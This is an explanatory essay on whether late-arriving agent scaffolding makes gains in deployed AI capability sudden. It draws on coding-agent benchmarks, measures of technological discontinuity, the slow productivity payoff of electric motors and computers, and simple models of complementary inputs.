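# Does late-arriving agent scaffolding make jumps in deployed AI capability more sudden?

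## What an agent scaffold is, and what counts as a jump

An agent scaffold is the software around an AI model, the trained network, that turns it into an agent, a system that works through a task in many steps by using tools and taking in the results. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes a language model as taking in text and producing text. Everything else that a product such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex does on a programmer's computer, from opening files to running tests, happens through the scaffold. Many engineers say "harness" instead, which in practice means nearly the same thing.

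A better scaffold, the software around a model, can let an existing model get more done without any new training. If models become strong before good scaffolds exist, one new scaffold might give people within weeks capabilities that would otherwise have reached them over years. This idea draws on the history of electric motors and computers, which raised productivity only after long delays.

### One bug, with and without a scaffold

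Most of the evidence on scaffolds comes from programming, and much of it from SWE-bench, a test that appeared in October 2023. According to *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026), SWE-bench consists of 2,294 real problem reports from twelve Python projects. A system has to find the relevant files, write a patch (a set of changes to the code) and pass tests it cannot see. One such report, from the website framework Django, is about a function called slugify, which turns a title into text fit for a web address and no longer works as it used to.

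A model that answers once receives the report and, at best, a few files that a search program picked out beforehand. It produces one patch and cannot revise it. If the fault is in another file, the model has to guess at code it wasn't given. Nothing runs the code, so a misspelt variable name stays in the patch.

A scaffold runs the same model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. For the slugify bug, the early rounds might search the project for the function's name, open the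 file and reproduce the error. Later rounds edit the code and run the tests. The loop stops when the model returns a final message for the user. Without the loop, de Macedo (2026) writes in *What makes a harness a harness*, the system "answers once and stops".

An agent scaffold doesn't need much code. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents for *Harness Engineering*. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, is roughly 100 lines of Python in total and has a single tool, the command line. Claude Code has 43 tools and Codex has about 1.1 million lines of code, but most of the code in such products is for safety, the user interface and connections to other software, and has little to do with finishing the task.

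Each round makes the prompt longer, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The scaffold therefore has to determine what stays in the prompt. Mini-SWE-agent lets the history grow, while Codex replaces it with a shorter version once it passes a set length. This can lose details the model still needs, such as the name of the one test that still fails. Memory is information kept beyond the context window or the session, such as a progress file or a note on how to run the project's tests.

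Some scaffolds also check the model's work. The agent Aider checks the code for errors after each edit, feeds any failures back to the model and tries again, up to three times by default. Another agent, Hermes, runs its check before accepting a final answer. If the agent has changed code files but produced no fresh evidence that the code works, the software rejects the answer and continues the loop.

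A small check can determine whether an agent passes a task. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes the log of an agent that worked on the slugify bug. The agent changed a handful of lines in the right file, and its tests passed. It then committed the change, the normal way to save work in the version-control program Git. But the evaluation software collected only changes waiting to be committed, so it received an empty patch and recorded a failure. Hao and colleagues report that adding a step to inspect the waiting changes before finishing can raise the pass rate by over 2%.

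A scaffold can also call other models, or further copies of the same one. Claude Code, for example, can hand research or verification to sub-agents and combine what they return. This can get expensive. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a case in which one model was given the same request to build a computer game in two different setups. As a single agent, it took 20 minutes and $9 and produced a broken game. In a fuller scaffold with several agents, it took 6 hours and $200 and produced a working one. The paper also lists eight scaffold components, two of which add no skill: a sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach, and a permission model, which determines what it may do without asking.

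Gertler and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, in an early set-up that fetched some files and asked for an answer, and 28.3% in a scaffold called CodeR. CodeR divides the work among several agents, so part of that gain presumably comes from extra computation. A scaffold does not always help. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) gives results for a model trained to work inside the scaffold SWE-agent, on the much smaller job of writing a single method. The model scored 66.6 without the scaffold, 39.6 with the scaffold and a limit of ten steps, and 63.5 with 75 steps.

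### What a model could do, has done, and does for its users

In the slugify log, the agent had a fix that passed its own tests, but the scoreboard showed a failure. This illustrates the difference between latent and elicited capability, which people often confuse. *Latent capability* is what a model could do under the best scaffold and prompting anyone could build for it. *Elicited capability* is what somebody has shown it doing with a particular scaffold and budget. Nobody observes latent capability directly, since nobody can try every scaffold, and it can stay hidden for a while. *The Elicitation Game* notes numerous cases in which people drew new abilities out of models, sometimes long after release.

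Hao and colleagues give a rough sense of the gap. They tested five leading scaffolds on the same 300 bugs, all running GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The best scaffold solved 147 bugs, while 184 were solved by at least one of the five and only 52 by all five. They conclude that the 37 bugs solved only by other scaffolds look like failures of the model but are really failures of the best scaffold.

That probably gives scaffolds too much credit. Agents' results vary from run to run, so five runs of the same scaffold would also solve more bugs between them than any single run. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three newer models in three scaffolds each on 642 programming tasks. The choice of scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variation in success, the task for 32%, and differences between runs for about 65%. So an unknown share of the 37 is due to luck. Lucky successes count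 as latent capability if some scaffold could pick the good attempt out of the bad ones. In bug fixing, a scaffold often can, by running tests. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) reports separately how many tasks a model solves in at least one of several tries, which it treats as attainable capability, and how many it solves every time.

*Deployed capability* is what people and organizations get AI systems to do in ordinary use. A developer whose employer allows only a chat window still gets the one-shot answer to the slugify bug, whatever a research team has shown on a leaderboard. Her colleague has a good agent but has set it to ask before every command, so it stops at the first question while the colleague is at lunch. In this second case the model and the scaffold are both adequate, and the permission setting is what limits the work.

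An *overhang* is latent capability that nobody has yet elicited and that a modest further investment could release. A *deployment overhang* is autonomy or ability that existing products could exercise but users do not yet give them. Estimates of both are uncertain. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* guesses that the gap between latent and elicited capability has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because newer training methods already bring out much of what is easy to elicit. The same contributor allows that messier real-world work may be different.

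Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed scaffold effects on a public leaderboard of agents. They sensibly recommend testing models in the scaffold people will use if the goal is to learn how they will perform in deployment, and taking the best result from several scaffolds if the goal is to learn their maximum performance.

### Measuring a jump in years

The most developed measure of suddenness comes from AI Impacts, a research group that looked for abrupt progress across the history of technology. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure well above the level expected from past progress, and gives its size as the number of years of past progress it equals. For instance, a leap in chess programs in 2007 equaled a little over five years of past progress.

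AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the arithmetic:

*size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed*

Suppose a benchmark score has risen by 10 points a year and stood at 40 a year ago. The trend predicts 50 today, but with a new scaffold, the score is 80. The extra 30 points would have taken three years at the earlier rate, so the discontinuity is three years.

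AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals at least a hundred. It found even the ten-year ones rare. These thresholds suit technologies such as steamships better than AI benchmarks, which have a maximum score. On a 100-point test where scores rise 10 points a year, a ten-year discontinuity would require a rise of 100 points above trend, which is the whole scale. A jump of three years' progress can still matter a great deal if safety tests or laws were written for the lower level of capability.

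AI Impacts does not count a jump as a discontinuity if it only makes up the progress expected during a stall, even a stall of a century. Suppose scores on the benchmark reach 40, stall for three years because no good scaffold exists, then rise to 70 in a week. Those 30 points equal the progress expected over the three years, so the discontinuity is zero, although anyone who lived through that week would have called the rise sudden.

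Real stalls are rarely complete, and then the answer hangs on which stretch of the past counts as the trend. Here are two invented histories with the same models and the same end point:

| Year | Steady scaffold work | Late scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 50 | 41 |
| 2 | 60 | 42 |
| 3 | 70 | 70 |

In the last year of the late history, the score rises by 28 points. That is a discontinuity of 1.8 years if the trend is the older rate of 10 points a year, and 27 years if it is the recent rate of 1 point a year. AI Impacts leaves the choice of trend to the researcher's judgement, which is reasonable for old and patchy data. But a late scaffold can then look like either an insignificant change or a historic break, depending on which trend the researcher chooses.

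### What goes on the chart

The choice of measure matters at least as much. AI Impacts illustrates this with the cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton. One could plot how much cotton a gin can process per minute in perfect laboratory conditions, how much users actually process in a day, the cost, the number of gins in use, or the injuries. A new gin need not change all of these trends at once. The close equivalents for scaffolds are benchmark scores, work done by users, cost, adoption and harm.

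A new scaffold can sharply reduce the amount of text a model processes while barely changing its score. When Dan and colleagues moved the open-weight model Kimi K3 from mini-SWE-agent to another scaffold, Pi, the share of tasks it solved slipped from 97.5% to 96.0%, while the text it processed per solved task fell by half, from 2.6 million tokens (word fragments) to 1.3 million. The change would appear as a step on a chart of tokens per solved task but would hardly be visible on a chart of scores. Scores this high also leave little room for a jump, as even the best system in the same tests solved 99.4%.

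Gundlach and colleagues found that changing the scaffold sometimes made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper. Progress in algorithms typically cuts the price of a given performance about tenfold a year, so they equate the strongest cases to roughly two years of progress. They measured these gains against a general-purpose scaffold, and they note that many of the same scaffolds would look far better against a baseline without tools.

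Another common measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. A scaffold that keeps agents on task during long runs could lengthen the time horizon without changing scores on short tasks. Some measures start at zero, such as the number of bugs that agents fix overnight without supervision. The first such fix is an infinite jump by the formula, and AI Impacts treats these cases separately.

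Whether a rise counts as a jump also depends on the time scale. In the table, the largest one-year rise is 28 points in the late history and 10 in the steady one. Over the full three years, both rise by 30. A company that plans by the quarter and a legislature that takes three years to pass a bill would therefore give different answers, both correct.

### The question

Suppose two histories have the same models, but scaffolds arrive late in one and are developed early and steadily in the other. Let *D(t)* be deployed capability at time *t*, on a stated measure, and let *w* be a window, such as three months or a year. Late scaffolding makes progress more sudden if the largest value of *D(t + w) − D(t)* is greater in the late history than in the early one.

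Put this way, the question doesn't depend on the choice of past trend, and a stall followed by catching up counts as a jump. Under this definition, the claims that scaffolds matter, that they come late, and that what they add arrives suddenly each need separate evidence. Scaffolds could matter enormously and still produce a smooth curve if engineers improved them a little every month. They could also come late but spread so slowly among users that *D(t)* never jumps.

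The early history is hypothetical, and "the same models" is a simplification. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* points out that developers now train frontier models using particular scaffolds. Abilities that once needed scaffolding also tend to move into the model. If good scaffolds had come earlier, the models trained with them would have been different.

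## Why electricity and computers raised productivity only after long delays

American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s, but their productivity did not surge until the 1920s. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) compares this delay with the slow payoff from computers. Both technologies needed *complements*, other things that raise a technology's value. For electric motors, these included redesigned buildings, new machine tools and cheap power from a grid. Scaffolds may be similar complements for AI models. The history helps in judging how long a technology's gains can be delayed and whether they then arrive suddenly.

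### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical factory of 1880, one steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned a metal shaft that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts carried the motion from this line shaft to shorter shafts, and from those to the machines. As Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires*, the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the line shaft, regardless of the order in which the work was done. The shafts turned from morning to night even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory. A large plant had thousands of feet of shafting and thousands of drip oilers, which workers had to fill every day.

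The first motors changed little of this. Owners replaced the steam engine with a motor that turned the same shafts. In 1895 a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, ran 1,200 looms from one motor in the basement, near the old engines. The mill benefited from getting its power by wire from a dam upriver, but the shafts and belts inside the building stayed as they were. Many large factories had no reason to install even one motor, since a big steam engine was still cheaper to run.

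From the early 1890s, some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, probably the first to do this on a large scale, had 43 motors. A department could stop when it had no work, or run late without turning every shaft in the factory. This arrangement, called group drive, typically saved 20 to 25% of the coal. But fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3% of a product's cost, so even a 25% saving cut total costs by less than 1%.

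The freedom to arrange the factory differently was worth more. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a plant in Connecticut with six wings at right angles to the main building. Wires easily carried power around those corners, which belts could hardly have done.

Unit drive gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts. It often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as driving machines in groups, because each motor had to cover its own machine's peak, while machines sharing a motor rarely all drew full power at once. This looked wasteful, and in the 1890s most engineers advised against unit drive for all but the largest machines.

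But once the shafts were gone, machines could be arranged in the order of the work, so materials moved between steps without doubling back. Cranes could travel overhead, and some new buildings had skylights. Operators could change a machine's speed without stopping to shift a belt. S. M. Vauclain, the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times the power of shafts and belts.

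In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30%, or even more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The figures came from meetings of engineers who were mostly keen on motors, and Crocker did not say how long each factory took to achieve the gain.

### Why factories took so long

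By 1904 most observers expected unit drive to become standard for nearly all large tools. It became the most common way of driving machinery only after the First World War, and in 1926 a General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many uses.

According to David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, factories were slow to adopt electric power before the 1920s largely because it did not pay to replace steam and water-powered plants that still worked. An owner who added motors to an existing building saved a little fuel but did not get the better layout, which required writing off equipment he had already paid for. A company building a new factory could use the better layout without that loss. Some owners never changed over. A shoe factory in Maine, for example, used a motor to turn its line shafts until 1962.

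Other complements were late too. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their products for unit drive. A 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend. Small firms often could not afford their own generators, so they had to wait for electric utilities. Devine reports that factories generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity in 1909, and that by 1919 they bought electricity for 57% of it. The real price of purchased electricity fell substantially only after about 1914 to 1917.

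Even with the right equipment, productivity gains were "not automatic", in Devine's words. In 1905 Detroit Edison, a power company, offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering free of charge, because its customers needed help putting the motors to use. As factories gained experience with group drive, they removed the intermediate shafts and shortened the main ones, often to 30–50 feet. Many owners had bought motors to save coal and found the more valuable savings only later.

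Results presumably varied a lot between early adopters. Crocker reported higher output in most cases but not all. The engineer who defended group drive in 1926 thought it was hard to tell which system was better without knowing all of a factory's operating conditions. Neither remark shows how much results varied, or how much of that variation disappeared as managers learned.

### The surge of the 1920s

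The following table combines Devine's figures for electricity's share of the power that drove factory machinery with two productivity indexes that both start at 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

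The electric share rose by about 28 percentage points in the 1910s and 25 in the 1920s, so motors spread at much the same pace in both decades. But output per hour rose by 12% in the 1910s and 72% in the 1920s. Output per unit of capital fell until 1919 and then recovered, which fits owners first adding motors to their old equipment and only later replacing it.

Economists often prefer to measure *total factor productivity* (TFP), which rises when a factory produces more from the same amount of labor and capital. David and Wright report that TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, and by about 2% a year from 1929 to 1937. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so the cause can't have been a few inventions in a few trades. Output per unit of capital also rose more in industries that had electrified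 more.

The upper of Crocker's two figures for the gain from unit drive was 30%. Even if every factory had switched to unit drive between 1919 and 1929 and gained that much, productivity would have risen by only 2.7% a year, about half the actual rate. In fact, fewer factories switched in that decade, since some had unit drive before 1919 and others still lacked it in 1929. Either a factory designed from scratch around motors gained a lot more than 30%, or other changes caused much of the growth.

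David and Wright favor a combination of causes for the surge. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly industrial wage was 50 to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than ten years earlier. Employers hired more selectively, and workers stayed longer. At the same time, Ford's mass-production methods were spreading, and companies were investing heavily in new plants, where they could use unit drive from the start. Redesigned factories suited steady, experienced workers because one mistake could disrupt the whole flow. It is hard to say how much of the surge was due to electricity alone.

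Britain electrified its factories later than the United States, so it is a rough test of whether a later start makes the gain sharper. It set up a national electricity board in 1926 and built most of its grid between 1929 and 1933. Electric power then spread through British factories faster than it had through American ones, and by the end of the 1930s the two countries' factories were about equally electrified. David and Wright attribute this to the advantage of a follower, which can adopt a finished system without repeating the pioneer's mistakes.

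Yet TFP growth in British manufacturing rose only from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, well below the American rate in the 1920s. Britain had also lost export markets and was struggling with an overvalued pound, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the British case suggests that a complement can arrive late and spread quickly without a very large rise in output.

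### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that American total factor productivity grew by about 1.45% a year from 1929 to 1966 but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989, after adjustment for changes in the quality of labor and capital.

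Economists offered three kinds of explanation for the productivity slowdown: the gains were missing from the statistics, enthusiasts had oversold computers, or the benefits would come only after a long transition. David mainly favored the third but thought all three were partly true. Bad statistics cannot explain the whole slowdown. Services such as finance, where output is hard to measure, had grown as a share of the economy, but this shift accounts for less than 12% of the fall in the growth of output per hour.

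Offices used their first personal computers much as mills had used their first motors. Many companies kept their large central computers and used the new machines as little more than screens for them. Personal computers also replaced word processors designed for specific jobs, such as producing contracts and insurance forms. The newer machines could do far more, but even producing a letter now depended on someone maintaining style sheets, backups and file servers, and handling repairs. David notes that owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price. He thinks the general-purpose design helped people invent new uses for computers but did little to make routine tasks more efficient.

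The best evidence that productivity gains from computers take time comes from individual companies. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003), in *Computing Productivity*, studied 527 large American firms between 1987 and 1994. They compared the growth of each firm's computer use with the growth of its output and productivity over periods of different lengths. Over one year, computers contributed about as much as expected from a normal investment. Over five to seven years, their contribution was up to five times as large.

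A natural reading is that a company first buys computers and then spends years reassigning work, training people and dropping old procedures. *Beyond Computation*, another paper by Brynjolfsson and Hitt, finds from case studies and company data that these organizational investments strongly affect how much computers are worth to a firm. It also concludes that the link between computers and productivity appeared well before the surge in the national statistics. Probably too few companies had reorganized early to raise the national average noticeably.

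The five-to-seven-year result is somewhat uncertain. Errors in companies' records of their computers can obscure the small changes of a single year more easily than the large changes of seven, so part of the apparent growth in returns might come from better measurement over long periods. Successful firms may also buy more computers because they are successful. Still, the result does not support the idea that a typical firm's gain arrived all at once.

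### The productivity J-curve

When a company reorganizes, its accounts record the time spent as a cost but mostly leave out what the company gains, such as better procedures and trained staff. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that this distorts productivity figures whenever a general purpose technology arrives, meaning one that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. Measured productivity first dips below the true level and later rises above it, so the error over time traces a J.

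A hypothetical company has 100 employees, who each make one unit of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and work out a new way of running the business. In the third year they return to their old jobs, and the new procedures add four units a year to the company's output.

| Year | People making goods | People redesigning the work | Goods made | Goods plus the value of the redesign work |
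|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 104 | 104 |

A statistician who counts only goods and employees sees productivity fall by 10% and then rise by almost 16% in a single year. But ten of the 14 units added that year come from people going back to their old jobs. If the redesign work counts as output, as a new machine would, production never falls, and it rises in year 3 by only four units, which are the return on the earlier investment. A full calculation would also count the new procedures as an input in year 3, and would show no change in true TFP.

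The jump is real for customers, who could buy 90 units in year 2 and 104 in year 3. The only illusion is that the company suddenly became 16% better at what it does.

The jump also mostly disappears in the average of many companies if they reorganize at different times. Suppose that a tenth of all companies start this process each year for ten years. Average output per employee falls from 100 to 98, then rises to 104 by year 12. The largest one-year rise in the average is 1.4 units, a tenth of the largest one-year rise at each company.

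For a whole economy, the size of the error depends on how quickly investment is growing. In a simplified form of the equation that Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive:

*true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (m − 1) × s × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)*

Here *m* is the total value, including the hidden part, that a company creates for each dollar of recorded investment, and *s* is recorded investment as a share of output. Suppose *m* is 10 and *s* is 2%. Early on, investment grows by 10% a year and the capital stock by 5%, so measured productivity growth is 0.9 percentage points too low. Later, investment growth slows to 2% while the capital stock still grows by 5%, so measured growth is about 0.5 points too high. Measured annual productivity growth would then have risen by 1.4 points even though true growth had not changed.

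To estimate *m*, the economists used stock market values. If investors value a company at far more than the assets in its accounts, the difference may reflect its hidden assets. For software and computer hardware, they relied on an earlier study in which each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value, and they used 10 in their main calculations. But share prices also reflect market power and sometimes investor excitement, so the true figure could be much lower.

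Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost no net error for research and development, where investment has been steady for decades, but a large one for software. In the published version (2021), they estimated that American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official figure, after correcting for hidden investment in software and hardware. The gap was already 11.3% at the end of 2004, according to a revised version of the 2018 paper.

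These estimates make it harder to explain sudden gains with the J-curve. Measured TFP grew by 1.63% a year from 1995 to 2004, when computers finally seemed to raise productivity, and then by only 0.40% a year from 2005 to 2017. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that official figures understated growth in the late 1990s, while companies were still investing heavily in software. This suggests that hidden investment made the boom look, if anything, weaker than it was.

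Hidden investment doesn't explain the later slowdown either. The gap widened from 11.3% to 15.9%, which adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth after 2004, much less than the 1.23-point drop. The estimates start in the 1960s, so they can't show how much of the electrical surge in the 1920s was a return on earlier, uncounted work. The fall and recovery in output per unit of capital looks like a J-curve, but it involves buildings and machines that the statistics did count.

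### How far the comparison holds

Some economists thought the forty years factories needed to become more productive with electric motors were a poor guide to how long offices would need with computers. Computers seemed to be spreading much faster than motors had, and one critic, Jack Triplett, pointed out that their prices were falling much faster too.

David replied in 2000 that computers had spread at about the same rate as the electric motors he thought mattered, those that drove machines on the factory floor. The share of those motors grew by 26.2% a year from 1899 to 1914, and computers' share of the services that businesses get from their equipment grew by 26.4% a year from 1979 to 1997. Computers did spread faster on the simplest measure. Their share of equipment services took 18 years to go from about 0.5% to 38%, while electric motors took 25 years to make the same climb as a share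 of the power in American factories.

That match is less impressive than it looks. David extrapolated the 1997 figure from data that ended in 1992, and both shares started from very low levels, where small increases produce high growth rates.

David cited estimates that computer services became 7.9% cheaper each year from 1987 to 1993, and electric power 7.0% cheaper each year from 1899 to 1948. He admitted that these periods are too different to compare, and looked for a period equally early in the history of electricity. Between 1892 and 1902 the price of power fell by only 1.3% a year, which supports the skeptics more than it supports him, though it fell by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. David concluded only that differences in price are no reason to dismiss the comparison. His better argument is that the price of power was never what held factories back most, because they had to change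 so much else.

David also cautioned that the similar numbers may be a coincidence, and that the dynamo's history does not prove that computers must eventually bring a surge in productivity, let alone when. He did note that, by simple algebra, a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after it has passed the halfway mark in its adoption. New methods usually spread along an S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle, and by then average costs are already lower, so each further saving is proportionally larger. The early years are therefore a bad time to judge a technology, but the acceleration this pattern produces is gradual.

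### A long delay, but how sudden a gain?

Both histories support the claim of a long delay. About four decades passed between the first factory motors and the productivity surge of the 1920s, and more than two between the microprocessor and the productivity improvement of the late 1990s. But these cases are famous partly because the delay was so long. Devine notes that factories switching from water to steam before 1870 needed much smaller design changes. The delay also depends on what people have to replace. Installing a new agent scaffold doesn't require a new building, so forty years is not a sensible forecast for software.

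The evidence for a sudden gain is weaker and depends on whose gain we mean. A jump is quite plausible for a single plant. A company that moved from an old mill into a new factory with unit drive could have gained Crocker's 20 or 30% within a year or two, although his figures don't establish this. Companies that bought computers seem to have gained more slowly, with returns that built up over five to seven years.

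The productivity gain of the 1920s was about the most dramatic on record for a whole economy, and it still took a decade. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by 5.3% a year, compared with 0.7% a year between 1889 and 1909. By AI Impacts' formula, applied to percentage growth, one year at the faster rate is a discontinuity of a little over six years. If we treat the whole decade as a single step, the discontinuity is 64 years. The break therefore looks enormous in data with one figure per decade, even though productivity rose by only roughly 5% from one year to the next.

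A single plant's productivity might jump when it changed over, but national productivity could have jumped only if most factories had done so at the same time. The change required a new building, and most owners put it off for as long as the old one still worked.

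## Why supplying a missing part can raise performance abruptly

A factory owner who bought electric motors but kept the old layout gained little, because motors and layout were complements. Two inputs are complements if having more of one raises the gain from adding to the other. The simplest formula for complements is a product. Suppose an agent's output is *M × S*, where *M* is the quality of the model and *S* the quality of the scaffold, each between 0 and 1. At first *M* is 0.2 and *S* is 0.1, so output is 0.02. A much better model, with *M* at 0.8, raises output by only 0.06. If a new scaffold then lifts *S* to 0.8, output rises by another 0.56.

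The contrast is sharper if output equals the smaller of the two numbers. In that case the better model adds nothing, because the scaffold still limits output to 0.1, and the later scaffold adds 0.7. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* applies the same idea to whole economies, where a problem at one point in a production chain can cut output substantially.

The input that arrives last tends to get the credit for the gain. If the scaffold had come first under the product formula, it would have added 0.14, and the better model would then have added 0.48. The early improvement looks small only in absolute terms. Quadrupling *M* quadruples output whenever it happens, so a logarithmic chart would show the better model's contribution clearly.

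### Why firms change many practices at once

Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, used complementarity to explain why manufacturers were giving up mass production for advanced equipment, wider product ranges, faster responses to demand and new forms of organization. Their mathematics doesn't require smooth curves, so it covers choices that a firm can't make in small steps, such as whether to buy a machine.

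A hypothetical factory makes a monthly profit of $100,000 with old machines and long production runs. Flexible machines alone would lower its profit to $95,000, because they cost more and long runs make no use of their flexibility. Short runs alone would lower it to $90,000, because the old machines take hours to reset. Both changes together would raise it to $120,000. A manager who tries one change at a time sees profit fall each time and reverses the change.

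Now suppose flexible machines start out much more expensive and gradually get cheaper. The factory has no reason to switch until making both changes would give it a profit of $100,000, the same as it earns now. A manager who switches at that point transforms the factory, but profit doesn't jump. It rises smoothly as machines get cheaper still. If the manager doesn't notice the opportunity until both changes would give a profit of $120,000, profit jumps by 20% when the factory switches. So complementarity makes the practices change together, but profit jumps because the factory switches late.

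Some evidence suggests that such changes improve performance when made together. *Change and Complementarities in the New Competitive Landscape*, a survey of European firms covering 1992 to 1996, found that high-performing firms innovated more than low-performing ones, and in different ways, as the theory predicts. But successful firms may also have more money to spend on innovation.

Complements don't always arrive together, though. Stolyarov and Jovanovic (2000), in *Optimal Adoption of Complementary Technologies*, show that if each upgrade has a fixed cost, a firm may upgrade two inputs at different dates even when they are extremely complementary. *Learning, Complementarities, and Asynchronous Use of Technology* adds that if people need time to learn one input, buying the others immediately ties up money in equipment the firm can't yet use fully. *The Diffusion of Modern Manufacturing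 Practices* concluded from detailed data on clothing manufacturers that complementarities may emerge over time instead of all at once.

### The O-ring theory

The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components. It exploded because the launch took place at a temperature that made one of them, the seals called O-rings, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, analyzed work of this kind, in which a mistake in any one task can ruin the product. Leaving out capital, his formula is:

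*expected output = V × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ*

Here *V* is output if every task goes perfectly, and each *q* is the average share of the product's value that remains after one task. A *q* of 0.95 can describe a worker who ruins the product 5% of the time and otherwise works perfectly, or one who always reduces its value by 5%.

Small differences in skill multiply across workers. Ten workers with a *q* of 0.95 produce about 60% of the maximum, and ten with a *q* of 0.99 produce about 90%. Kremer used this effect to help explain why productivity differs so much between rich and poor countries. Improving one worker also helps most when the others are already good, so a firm with nine excellent workers gains more from an excellent tenth than a firm with nine careless ones.

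Kremer assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't do the work of one good chef. This assumption fits software agents less well, because a scaffold can run many attempts and keep one that passes a test.

### A task of fifty steps

Suppose an agent needs 50 steps to finish a task, and each step has a 5% chance of an error that ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the agent succeeds with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%. A scaffold that repairs 80% of the errors cuts the rate to 1% per step and raises success to 60.5%. In general, with an error rate *e*, a repaired share *r* and *n* steps:

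*probability of success = (1 − e × (1 − r))ⁿ*

The table applies this formula to tasks of three lengths. The last column gives the average for an equal mix of all three.

| Errors repaired | Errors left per step | 5 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 77.4% | 7.7% | 0.0% | 28.4% |
| 20% | 4% | 81.5% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 31.5% |
| 40% | 3% | 85.9% | 21.8% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
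| 60% | 2% | 90.4% | 36.4% | 0.0% | 42.3% |
| 80% | 1% | 95.1% | 60.5% | 0.7% | 52.1% |

On the 50-step task, repairing the first 40% of errors adds 14 percentage points to the success rate, and repairing the next 40% adds 39. A half-finished scaffold can therefore disappoint shortly before an improved version looks like a breakthrough. But the success rate rises continuously with the share of errors repaired, so engineers who raised that share a little every month would see faster and faster gains without a sudden jump.

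Repeated attempts can provide some of the gain before a good scaffold is available. Ten independent attempts at the 50-step task, without repairs, would include at least one success 55% of the time. This approach still needs a simple scaffold, made up of a loop to run the attempts and a reliable test to pick out a success, and it costs up to ten times as much as a single attempt.

### Smoothing across tasks

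Average success over the mix of tasks rises from about 28% to 52%. This 24-point gain is less than half the gain on the 50-step task alone, because the agent already completed most of the short tasks and still fails nearly all the long ones.

Fifty steps is close to the most favorable length for this scaffold. The gain peaks at 54 points for tasks of about 40 steps and is smaller for shorter and longer tasks. The smoothing doesn't depend on the choice of three lengths. On a benchmark with tasks spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000 steps, the scaffold raises average success from about 35% to 58%.

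The 50% time horizon changes much more, rising about fivefold from 13.5 steps to 69. Measured in working time, it would also rise about fivefold if every step took a person equally long. If the horizon had been doubling once a year, the gain from the scaffold would equal more than two years of progress.

Users can turn a smooth improvement back into a sudden change if they delegate only tasks they trust the agent to complete. Someone who delegates a task only if the agent will succeed at least half the time would delegate no 50-step tasks until the scaffold repaired about 72% of errors, and would then delegate all of them.

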